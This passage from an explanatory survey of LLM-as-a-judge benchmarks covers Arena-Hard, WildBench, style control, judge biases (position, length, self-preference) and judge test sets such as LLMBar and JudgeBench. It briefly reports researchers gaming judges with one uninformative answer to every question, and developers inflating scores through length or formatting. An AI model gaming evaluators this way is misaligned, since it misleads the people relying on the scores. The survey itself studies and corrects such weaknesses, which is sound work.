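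Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, separates size from reasoning more directly. The study covers 14 "decision models", classifiers that return a probability for each possible verdict and write no text. Huang and colleagues said PandaLM had also become a classifier, but the decision models aren't confined to one task. The best five matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning on five judge test sets. Scores on general leaderboards with no judging tasks predicted which decision models would judge well, so narrow training looks like a bigger handicap than being a classifier.

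These small judges are weak at checking whether an answer is correct. On JudgeBench, Kev-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 66.6%, while an ordinary language model of the same size scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it. With reasoning, a typical verdict took 117 seconds, against 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. Adding a reference answer from GPT-5.6 raised Kev-4B to 88.0% and 11 of the 14 decision models to between 90% and 93%, about level with the best reasoning judges. A developer comparing many versions of an assistant needs only one reference answer per request, but must still send the requests, though not the assistant's answers, to a commercial model. On long inputs, even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

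## How do Arena-Hard and WildBench tell strong models apart?

By 2024 the best models answered most of the requests in MT-Bench and AlpacaEval well, so those requests couldn't show which model was better. Two benchmarks from that year use harder requests, taken from records of what people had asked chatbots. Arena-Hard, from the researchers behind Chatbot Arena, uses requests that visitors typed into that site. WildBench uses requests from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between ChatGPT and its users.

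### How BenchBuilder picks 500 requests

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes BenchBuilder, the software that chose Arena-Hard's requests. BenchBuilder started with 200,000 requests from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. An embedding model then turned each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorted the requests into about 4,000 topics.

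Next, GPT-4 Turbo gave each request one point for each of seven qualities:

- Specificity: it asks for a well-defined output.
- Domain knowledge: the answer depends on knowing a particular field.
- Complexity: it has several parts or layers.
- Problem-solving: the assistant must work out a solution, not recite facts.
- Creativity: it calls for a creative approach.
- Technical accuracy: the answer must be precise and correct.
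- Real-world application: it relates to practical use.

The greeting "Yo, what up my brother" scores 0. A question asking who was president of the United States in 1975 scores 4. A physics exercise about an accelerating aeroplane scores 6, meeting every criterion except creativity. A request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video scores 7.

BenchBuilder discarded every request that scored below 6 and every topic that averaged below 5. (An earlier post by Arena gives the topic cut-off as 6.) From the more than 500 topics left, it picked 250 at random and took two requests from each, so that no popular topic could dominate. Scoring all the requests cost about $500. By comparison, GPQA, a set of about 500 multiple-choice questions written by experts, cost more than $120,000.

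GPT-4 Turbo's scoring was also checked against other models. On 200 requests, it agreed with the majority of three other models 85.6% of the time. A more useful test compared a stronger model's answers with a weaker one's on 50 requests at each score. In all three pairs of models tested, the difference was clearer on requests with higher scores.

### From verdicts to scores

The first version of Arena-Hard compares every model with a baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, receives both answers but must write its own before judging them. It then chooses one of five verdicts: either answer is significantly or slightly better, or they tie. It judges each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgements per model.

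A significant win or loss counts as three, a slight win or loss as one, and a tie as half a win. For example, a model that is slightly better than the baseline on 300 requests and slightly worse on 200 scores 60%. If the 200 losses are all significant, they count as 600, and the score falls to 300 / 900, or 33%.

A Bradley-Terry model estimates each assistant's strength from the verdicts, and the leaderboard converts these strengths into win rates against the baseline. Since every comparison includes the baseline, each win rate is essentially the assistant's weighted share of wins. The Bradley-Terry model matters more when researchers add other terms to it, as they do in style control.

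The software bootstraps the judgements 100 times and uses the middle 95% of the resulting scores as each model's confidence interval. On one version of the leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4, with an interval from 57.9 to 62.9.

### Three measures of a benchmark

Li and colleagues argue that rank correlation is a poor way to assess a benchmark because it ignores these margins. They propose three other measures.

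Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Claude 3 Opus's interval doesn't overlap Claude 3 Sonnet's (44.5 to 49.5), but it does overlap Gemma 2 27B's (55.4 to 59.9). The comparison used 20 models, which make 190 pairs. Arena-Hard's separability was 87.4% (166 pairs), and MT-Bench's was 22.6% (43 pairs).

Agreement with confidence compares the benchmark's ranking with a reference ranking, here Chatbot Arena's. A pair of models scores 0 if either ranking can't separate them. Otherwise it scores 1 if the rankings put them in the same order and −1 if they don't. The paper describes averaging these scores over all pairs, but Arena's post includes only pairs that the reference can separate. The published figures must follow the post's rule, because Arena-Hard scores 90.9%. Chatbot Arena separated only 85.8% of the pairs, so an average over all pairs couldn't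 exceed 85.8%.

The pair rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster. The bootstrapped scores give a probability P that one model is worse than the other, and O is 1 if the reference agrees that it is worse and 0 if not. Over N pairs,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (P − O)²

A lower score is better. A correct forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if made with 90% confidence and 0.16 if made with 60% confidence. A wrong forecast adds 0.81 or 0.36 at those same confidence levels. A benchmark that always gave 50% would score 0.25.

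The table shows the full comparison, with all English-language votes on Chatbot Arena as the reference.

| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Pair rank Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall's tau, another rank correlation | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
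| Cost per model | $20 | $10 | $10 |

Arena-Hard does best on every measure of quality, but it separates only eight more pairs than AlpacaEval. The paper's claim of three times the separation is a comparison with MT-Bench. MT-Bench left most pairs undecided, but it seems to have put nearly all the pairs it did separate in the right order, since its 26.6% agreement corresponds to about 43 of the 163 pairs that Chatbot Arena could separate. This is why MT-Bench has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval, which more often gave the wrong order with high confidence.

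High separability alone is weak evidence that a benchmark ranks models correctly, because a judge with strong but mistaken preferences will also separate them. When Li and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as Arena-Hard's judge, separability was still 81.6%, but the Spearman correlation with human votes fell to 70.5%. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro raised separability to 89.5% and the correlation to 96.5%.

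### Where the 98.6% comes from

The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 98.6% with human rankings, while the table above gives 93.2%. The higher figure comes from a comparison in which Li and colleagues used different human votes and calculated the scores differently.

| Arena-Hard scores | Human votes used as reference | Spearman correlation | Agreement with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | All English | 93.2% | 90.9% |
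| Unmodified | English, hard requests only | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Unmodified | English, hard requests only, style-controlled | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Style-controlled | English, hard requests only, style-controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% |

For 20 models, a correlation of 93.2% means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about two places, and 98.6% means they differ by about one. The last row is a reasonable test of whether a judge can replace voters on the same kind of request. But for a developer who wants to predict a model's place in the general ranking, 93.2% is the relevant figure.

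AlpacaEval's correlation here, 91.9% for 20 models, is also lower than the 0.98 its own paper reported for 38 models, but both figures correspond to a typical error of about two places in the ranking. An error of that size lowers the correlation more when the list is shorter. The two studies also used different sets of Arena votes. In the style-controlled comparison on hard requests, AlpacaEval's correlation fell further, to 88.1%, probably because its requests are simpler and it corrects only for length.

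### Style control

Style control estimates how two models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. Chatbot Arena introduced it for human votes in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The β terms are the models' strengths. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ terms measure how much each difference affects the vote. The ranking uses only the β terms. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses the same idea, but here all the models share one set of style coefficients.

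Each difference is relative to the total, so for lengths a and b the calculation starts from (a − b) / (a + b). With the same 20-token difference, answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two pairs alike.

Length mattered much more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models on Chatbot Arena, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Like AlpacaEval's correction, style control can remove credit for real quality. The three researchers give the example of working through a reasoning problem step by step.

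Arena-Hard applies the same method, style control, to its judge's verdicts, with the formatting counts divided by answer length. According to LMArena's project page, *Arena-Hard-Auto*, OpenAI's o1-mini led the ordinary leaderboard in November 2024 with a score of 92.0 and answers averaging 1,399 tokens. With style control, its score fell to 79.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 85.2 to 86.4 and took first place.

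Li and colleagues gave three models different style instructions to test whether developers could still exploit the judge's preferences. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B, raw | Llama 3.1 70B, style-controlled | Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw | Gemini 1.5 Flash, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
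| As much formatting as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| No formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

Asking Llama for detail raised its raw score by nine points but did not improve its style-controlled score. A few simple instructions are too little evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can game the corrected scores through length or formatting, since developers have subtler options. AlpacaEval's correction, for example, needed an extra penalty to limit the gains from cutting off weak answers. Even with Arena-Hard's style control, Gemini lost 13 points when told not to use formatting, either because its answers got worse or because the correction's four terms miss some of the style features that raise the judge's scores.

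Researchers can add more terms for other features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a version for Chatbot Arena that also covers emojis and emotional tone. But even after such corrections, the scores may reflect something other than substance. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 conference paper, finds that judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

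### Arena-Hard v2.0

The current version, Arena-Hard v2.0, has 500 hard requests and a separate set of 250 for creative writing. It uses stronger baselines than the first version, o3-mini for the hard set and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as the default judge, but *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the project's documentation names Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative.

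Yorke tested how much a v2.0 score varies when the same answers are graded again. GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4.1 mini's answers to the 500 hard requests against o3-mini's three times in one day, with the same instructions and its randomness turned off. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score hardly changed (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on Yorke's scale, where 50 is a draw). Between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of requests changed result, for example from a win to a tie, but these changes mostly cancelled out.

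A one-point change in score can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. Yorke scored the three runs by Arena-Hard's method and placed them among the published results of 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th, because several of its neighbours were within about two points. Arena-Hard can separate most pairs in a mixed group of models, but a difference of a point or two between neighbours means little.

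Researchers still use v2.0, but not always in the same way. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on training models, reports win rates on the creative set with GPT-4o as the judge and a different baseline. It also quotes the 98.6% correlation, which Li and colleagues measured on the first version with another judge. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses the name Arena-Hard v2.0 for a rubric that scores single answers from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language. Scores from these papers can't be compared with the official leaderboard.

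A hard benchmark with a strong baseline is also less useful for comparing weak models. *RSI Arena* (2026) tested ten models produced by AI agents, and all scored between 1.9 and 11.2 on Arena-Hard v2.0. Three of them tied at 4.9 but scored −13.4, −16.3 and −17.5 on WildBench in the same study.

### WildBench

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* to have a more natural mix of requests. They took English conversations of up to five turns from WildChat, removed toxic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks in roughly the same proportions as the original conversations, reviewed them by hand, and kept 1,024. Requests average 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval,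 and many tasks include earlier turns of the conversation.

Each WildBench task has a checklist of five to ten questions. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both wrote questions, to avoid relying on one model's idea of a good answer, and the researchers reviewed them. One user asked for a beautiful, poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the economic impact of the G20 summit. The checklist for that task covers the essay's length, its poetic language, and its use of the data and ancient Indian references the user wanted. The judge uses the checklist to guide its analysis but still gives one overall verdict.

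WildBench reports two scores. For WB-Score, GPT-4 Turbo grades a single answer from 1 to 10, and the benchmark rescales the grade S to (S − 5) × 2, so that a borderline answer gets 0. A full run takes ten minutes and costs about $5.

WB-Reward uses pairwise comparison and costs three to four times as much. It compares a model's answers with those of three baseline models of different strengths, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. The model gets 1 for a much better answer, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, and −0.5 or −1 for a worse one, and its final score is the average over the three baselines. On a scale where 100 means a much better answer every time, GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2 70B, for an average of 35.7. The range of baselines lets a weak model earn points against Llama 2 while still testing a strong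 one against GPT-4 Turbo.

WB-Reward also has a rule against length bias. If the judge rates the winning answer only slightly better, and that answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, the win becomes a tie. Lin and colleagues recommend 500 characters, but readers of the leaderboard can choose their own limit. The rule doesn't affect answers rated much better, so a judge that strongly favours length can still reward it.

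### How well WildBench matches human votes

Lin and colleagues compared the benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's ratings for hard English requests. They used the 14 models that had results on all of them, and looked separately at the top six.

| Score | Pearson, 14 models | Pearson, top six | Spearman, 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, 500-character rule | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| WB-Score | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.943 |
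| Arena-Hard | 0.925 | 0.909 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.951 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 0.952 | 0.865 | 0.960 |
| Average answer length | 0.554 | 0.472 | 0.376 |

WB-Reward has the highest figure in every column, but Arena-Hard ranks the 14 models better than WB-Score does. Lin and colleagues emphasise the top six because new models will compete with those, but small differences among only six models don't mean much. They chose the 500-character limit because it gave the best match with human votes, which makes WB-Reward look slightly better than it is. The validation covers only overall scores, so it doesn't show how often the judge's individual verdicts match a person's.

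The evidence that the checklists help is also weak. Removing them lowered WB-Score's correlation from 0.925 to 0.905. That drop of 0.020 is only slightly larger than the 0.015 gap between 0.925 and the 0.940 that the paper's main results give for the same score with checklists.

One case suggests that harder requests give a more believable ranking. A version of Llama 3 8B with extra preference training beat the much larger Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval, 44.7% to 34.4%, even after length control. The larger model led 60.4 to 53.9 on WildBench's WB-Score and 41.1 to 33.8 on Arena-Hard. On WildBench, the smaller model kept up on information-seeking and creative tasks but was generally weaker on other types of task.

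### What selecting for difficulty leaves out

Most requests to chatbots are easier than those in Arena-Hard. In a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena requests, only 17.9% scored 6 or more on the seven qualities. The cut-off also favours certain subjects. Because a request can lack only one of the seven qualities, it excludes requests that need neither technical accuracy nor problem-solving, such as one for a letter of condolence. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging made up over 57% of the first version of Arena-Hard, and Yorke counts only coding (253) and mathematics (247) requests in the hard set of v2.0.

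Testing only on hard prompts can change how a model compares with others. In LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Llama 3 8B did about as well as the March 2023 GPT-4 across all English requests but much worse on the hard ones. It scored 20.6 on Arena-Hard, where the same GPT-4 is the baseline and scores 50. That low score would have been a poor reason to reject Llama 3 8B as a cheap assistant for everyday questions.

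Yet hard requests seem to predict even the general ranking better than random ones do. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with two random samples of 500 Chatbot Arena requests, judging each pair of answers only once. The random samples separated 74.7% and 76.3% of model pairs, nearly as many as Arena-Hard's 80.5%, but their agreement with the human ranking was only 57.5% and 66.1%, against 84.2% for Arena-Hard. This is surprising, because the random requests were more like the ones people had voted on. One possible reason is that answers to easy requests differ mainly in style, so the judge's own preferences affect more of the verdicts.

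WildBench has a much wider mix of tasks than Arena-Hard, in proportions that follow those of real conversations. But it leaves out the easy tasks, so it represents the kinds of help people ask for better than it represents how difficult their requests usually are.

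## What distorts a judge's verdict, and how are judges themselves tested?

Harder requests don't improve a benchmark if the judge grades the answers badly. Researchers have studied three biases in particular: position bias, length bias and self-preference. The usual precaution, showing the judge the answers in both orders, addresses only position bias.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested for this by having GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening requests twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

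| Judge (2023) | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

This is a hard test, because even people could not tell some of the pairs apart. Renaming the assistants in the prompt raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, which suggests that it had partly favoured whichever answer came from "Assistant A". Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. The researchers left the examples out of their standard prompt because they made it more expensive and because consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy.

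Many newer judges show much less position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers with their built-in reasoning switched off. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models aren't always less biased, since GPT-5.4 had a gap of 8.3 points and GPT-5.4-mini only 1.3.

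Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, yet its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable. A small average gap can also hide the bias, because a judge may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often a verdict changed when the answers were swapped. For the median judge, this happened on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from a harder test, JudgeBench.

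The same judge can lean in opposite directions in different studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, 329 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed with the order, and 273 of those favoured the second summary. When Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed with the order, they favoured the second summary 794 times and the first once, although its gap on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. Position bias must therefore depend on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so a developer can't rely on figures from someone else's study.

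The usual remedies for position bias are to judge each pair of answers in both orders, as in the MT-Bench study, or to shuffle the order, as in AlpacaFarm. Shuffling takes fewer judgments, but the bias evens out only over many requests.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders takes twice as many judgments and can discard a lot of information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used older open models as judges, and 55.4% of the judges' verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places. A judge choosing at random would reverse only 50% of the time, so random error can't explain the result. The study counted each reversal as a tie, so more than half of the comparisons didn't show which answer was better.

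### Length bias

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers whatever their quality. The MT-Bench researchers tested for it with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted this version before the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in two of the 23 cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred it in 21 (91.3%).

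More polished padding can still bias some judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built answers from true and false statements so that they knew each answer's quality. They kept some answers terse and padded others with authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the padded one every time. But it marked answers down for obvious filler, so it was responding to apparent substance rather than length.

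The researchers then had 15 judges compare answers in sets of 30, each with five entirely correct answers, and checked how many of those five ranked in the top five. Llama 3.1 8B found 50% of them and GPT-4o-mini 56%. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found them all, but on only one to three sets each. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred the terse answers.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01, for GPT-4o-mini. This is compatible with the 100% result for the same model because the two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in much more than length, so the correlation can be close to zero even if the judge favours elaboration when everything else is equal. They also used only one prompt, and they warn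 against concluding that the bias has gone. The strongest judges probably have little length bias left, but the cheap ones that developers use for large evaluations need to be tested directly.

Swapping the order doesn't help with length, as the model that Xu and colleagues use makes clear. The log-odds that a judge picks answer a, shown first, over answer b are

θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the strength of the length bias, and κ is the advantage of coming first. Suppose that a and b are equally good, a is elaborated and b is terse, with c = 1 and κ = 0.5. Then a's log-odds of winning are 1.5 (an 82% chance) when it is shown first and 0.5 (62%) when it is shown second. Averaging the two log-odds gives 1, which removes the position effect but leaves the whole length effect, because a is the elaborated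 answer in both orders. In the test with 30 answers, the five judges with the clearest length bias found 61% of the best answers on average, with or without order swapping.

Another remedy is to estimate c and subtract its effect, but comparisons alone can't reveal c. If every elaborated answer were better by some amount δ and the length bias were weaker by the same δ, the judge would give the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues confirmed that collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help distinguish between the two explanations. Any estimate therefore rests on an assumption, usually that longer answers are no better on average. AlpacaEval's length regression makes a similar assumption about each model's answers.

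If the assumption is wrong, the correction does harm. On a set of news summaries where people gave longer summaries higher scores, it reduced the share of the best summaries that the ranking found from 52% to 43%. Xu and colleagues suggest two ways around this:

- Write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. Their quality is equal, so any consistent preference must come from the length or the position. This works for testing a judge, but not for grading ordinary answers.
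- Collect some comparisons with trusted verdicts, and apply the correction only if it matches them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted verdicts, this check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. It was cautious, though, and even with 40 verdicts it allowed only 59% of the corrections where length really was misleading.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. The MT-Bench researchers looked for it by comparing the win rates that model judges and people gave to six models. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to determine whether the models showed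 self-preference. A controlled experiment is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

Even this can overstate the bias, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). A model that answers a question badly may also judge answers to it badly, and will sometimes pick its own poor answer by mistake. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own poor answer, then replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. On AlpacaEval requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning on average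 and other models' inferior answers about 32%, so only seven points can be self-preference. Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 44% chance, 23 points more than it gave other models', which is still a large bias. Across the 16 models and nine datasets in the study, poor judging accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference on average.

Judges may also favour related models, but the obvious measure of this is misleading too. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers from the same families to 194 requests from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench. No model judged its own answers. The table shows the average share of a win that judges gave across both answer orders. The third column is calculated from the published figures, using the fact that each judge's shares must average 50%.

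| Family | Its own judge, on its answers | Its own judge, on other families' answers | Other judges, on its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Comparing the first and last columns is the better test of bias, because it shows how different judges treated the same answers. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The average for all four families was 6.7 points, and taking human verdicts into account did not reduce the effect. Comparing the first two columns makes Qwen's judge look biased by 16 points and Yi's look fair, but that comparison mostly measures quality, since Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst.

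Familiarity may partly cause the family effect. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. Adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

Telling a judge who produced an answer can also change its verdict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges score selections instead of written answers, which removes writing style as a clue to authorship. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the models' names therefore helps, but it doesn't remove stylistic clues from written answers.

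The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a family that isn't being tested, which is hard on a public leaderboard that includes every major developer. A panel of judges from several families can balance their preferences. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up changed 18.5% of the results. An advantage of 6.7 points would matter on a leaderboard, since neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten were typically about one point apart.

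### Judge test sets

Researchers have exploited judges' weaknesses to get top scores on these benchmarks while giving the same uninformative answer to every question. Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's won't always expose such weaknesses, because people share some of them. The comparison also can't show much progress in judges. The best of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched people's MT-Bench verdicts 85% of the time when ties were excluded, the same as GPT-4 in 2023. Test sets for judges instead use answers whose correct verdict is known.

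#### LLMBar

LLMBar (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*) tests whether a judge can tell an answer that follows the instruction from one that merely looks good. Of its 419 pairs of answers, 100 come from existing preference data and 319 are adversarial. To make the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers found two similar instructions, then had a weak model answer the first and a stronger model or a person answer the second. The judge sees only the first instruction, so the better-written answer is wrong because it responds to the second. The researchers discarded pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly, then checked the rest by hand.

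Guessing would score 50%. On a sample of 60 adversarial pairs, two experts agreed on 57, or 95%. GPT-4 scored 73.1% on the adversarial pairs with a simple prompt and 80.8% with added rules, such as putting the instruction before other qualities. It reached 82.8% when it also wrote its own criteria and a reference answer first. Reasoning before the verdict lowered its score, because it often led GPT-4 to favour the more polished answer. When GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders and reconciled any conflict, its consistency rose from 91.0% to 96.0%, but its accuracy was almost unchanged, at 80.1%.

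Cheap judges still have trouble with these pairs. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini was right on 94% of the ordinary pairs but only 58% of those made from similar instructions. In the pairs made from similar instructions, it chose the longer answer 40% of the time, though the longer answer was correct in only 13% of them. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to the known verdicts, raised its accuracy on these pairs to 86%, so those features must have caused many of its errors.

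#### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), on which PandaLM scored 13%, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Its questions have checkable answers and come from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the ones it got right only some of the time. Both answers in each of the 350 pairs come from the same model, so the judge can't rely on differences in style.

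A judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. It gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as chance, but a judge that guessed independently each time and never called a tie would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score 0%.

| Judge | JudgeBench accuracy | How scored |
|---|---|---|
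| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 50.9% | Both orders |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard's prompt | 56.6% | Both orders |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard's prompt | 64.3% | Both orders |
| o3-mini (high), Arena-Hard's prompt | 80.9% | Both orders |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | One order |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | One order |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | One order |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | One order |

The last four scores come from Norman and colleagues, who judged each pair once, so chance is 50%. GPT-4o scored ten points higher this way than when it judged each pair in both orders with Arena-Hard's prompt, which gives a rough idea of how much easier the single-judgment test is. Even allowing for that, the best judges of early 2026 have nearly solved JudgeBench.

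The early results also suggest that judging a hard answer is about as difficult as producing one. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. It was better at judging than solving in mathematics, but worse in coding. A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

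A judge that does well on one kind of test may do poorly on another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth of 21 judges at agreeing with people on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

#### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests reward models, but it works for judges too. It contains 1,865 requests in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. About 70% are unpublished and come from real users. In the first five areas, the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The ties area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The judge must rate every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

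The top score in 2025 was 84.1%, from a trained reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%. The hardest area was following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", where the best score was 66.3%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports scores between 54% and 62% for small judges, leaving out the ties area. These results give little idea of how the strongest current judges would do.

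A high score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be good for training. Malik and colleagues found that scores were good predictors of success in best-of-n sampling, but that results in reinforcement learning could be much worse if the reward model and the assistant came from different base models.

### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

A judge that ranks two models correctly can still be unreliable on individual answers. In the earlier example of 170 requests, a judge that got 30% of comparisons wrong still put the better model ahead, by 91 wins to 79 on average. But about 51 of its verdicts were wrong, including 30 of the weaker model's 79 wins. A developer who studied those 79 wins to find out where the better model needs work would be misled by 38% of them.

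Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges were each wrong 30% of the time, independently, their majority would be wrong about 16% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong 30% of the time.

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (October 2026), Ba, Mancenido and Pan examined how far one can trust a panel's verdict on a single item. Five open models judged all of LLMBar and 200 pairs from LLMEval², a collection of human preferences. Each model judged every pair in both orders and with three versions of the judging instructions, for a total of six conditions and 30 judgements per item. One item is a request for two rhymes for "moon". One answer is "Soon, Loon", and the other gives four words, including "Clone" and "Nore".

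Under the standard condition, the panel's majority was wrong on 37% of LLMBar items and 21% of LLMEval² items. The panel could be wrong even when its judges largely agreed, as on one LLMEval² item where four of the five chose the wrong answer. In a separate set of Chatbot Arena votes that Ba and colleagues also analysed, a panel unanimously disagreed with the human voter on one item.

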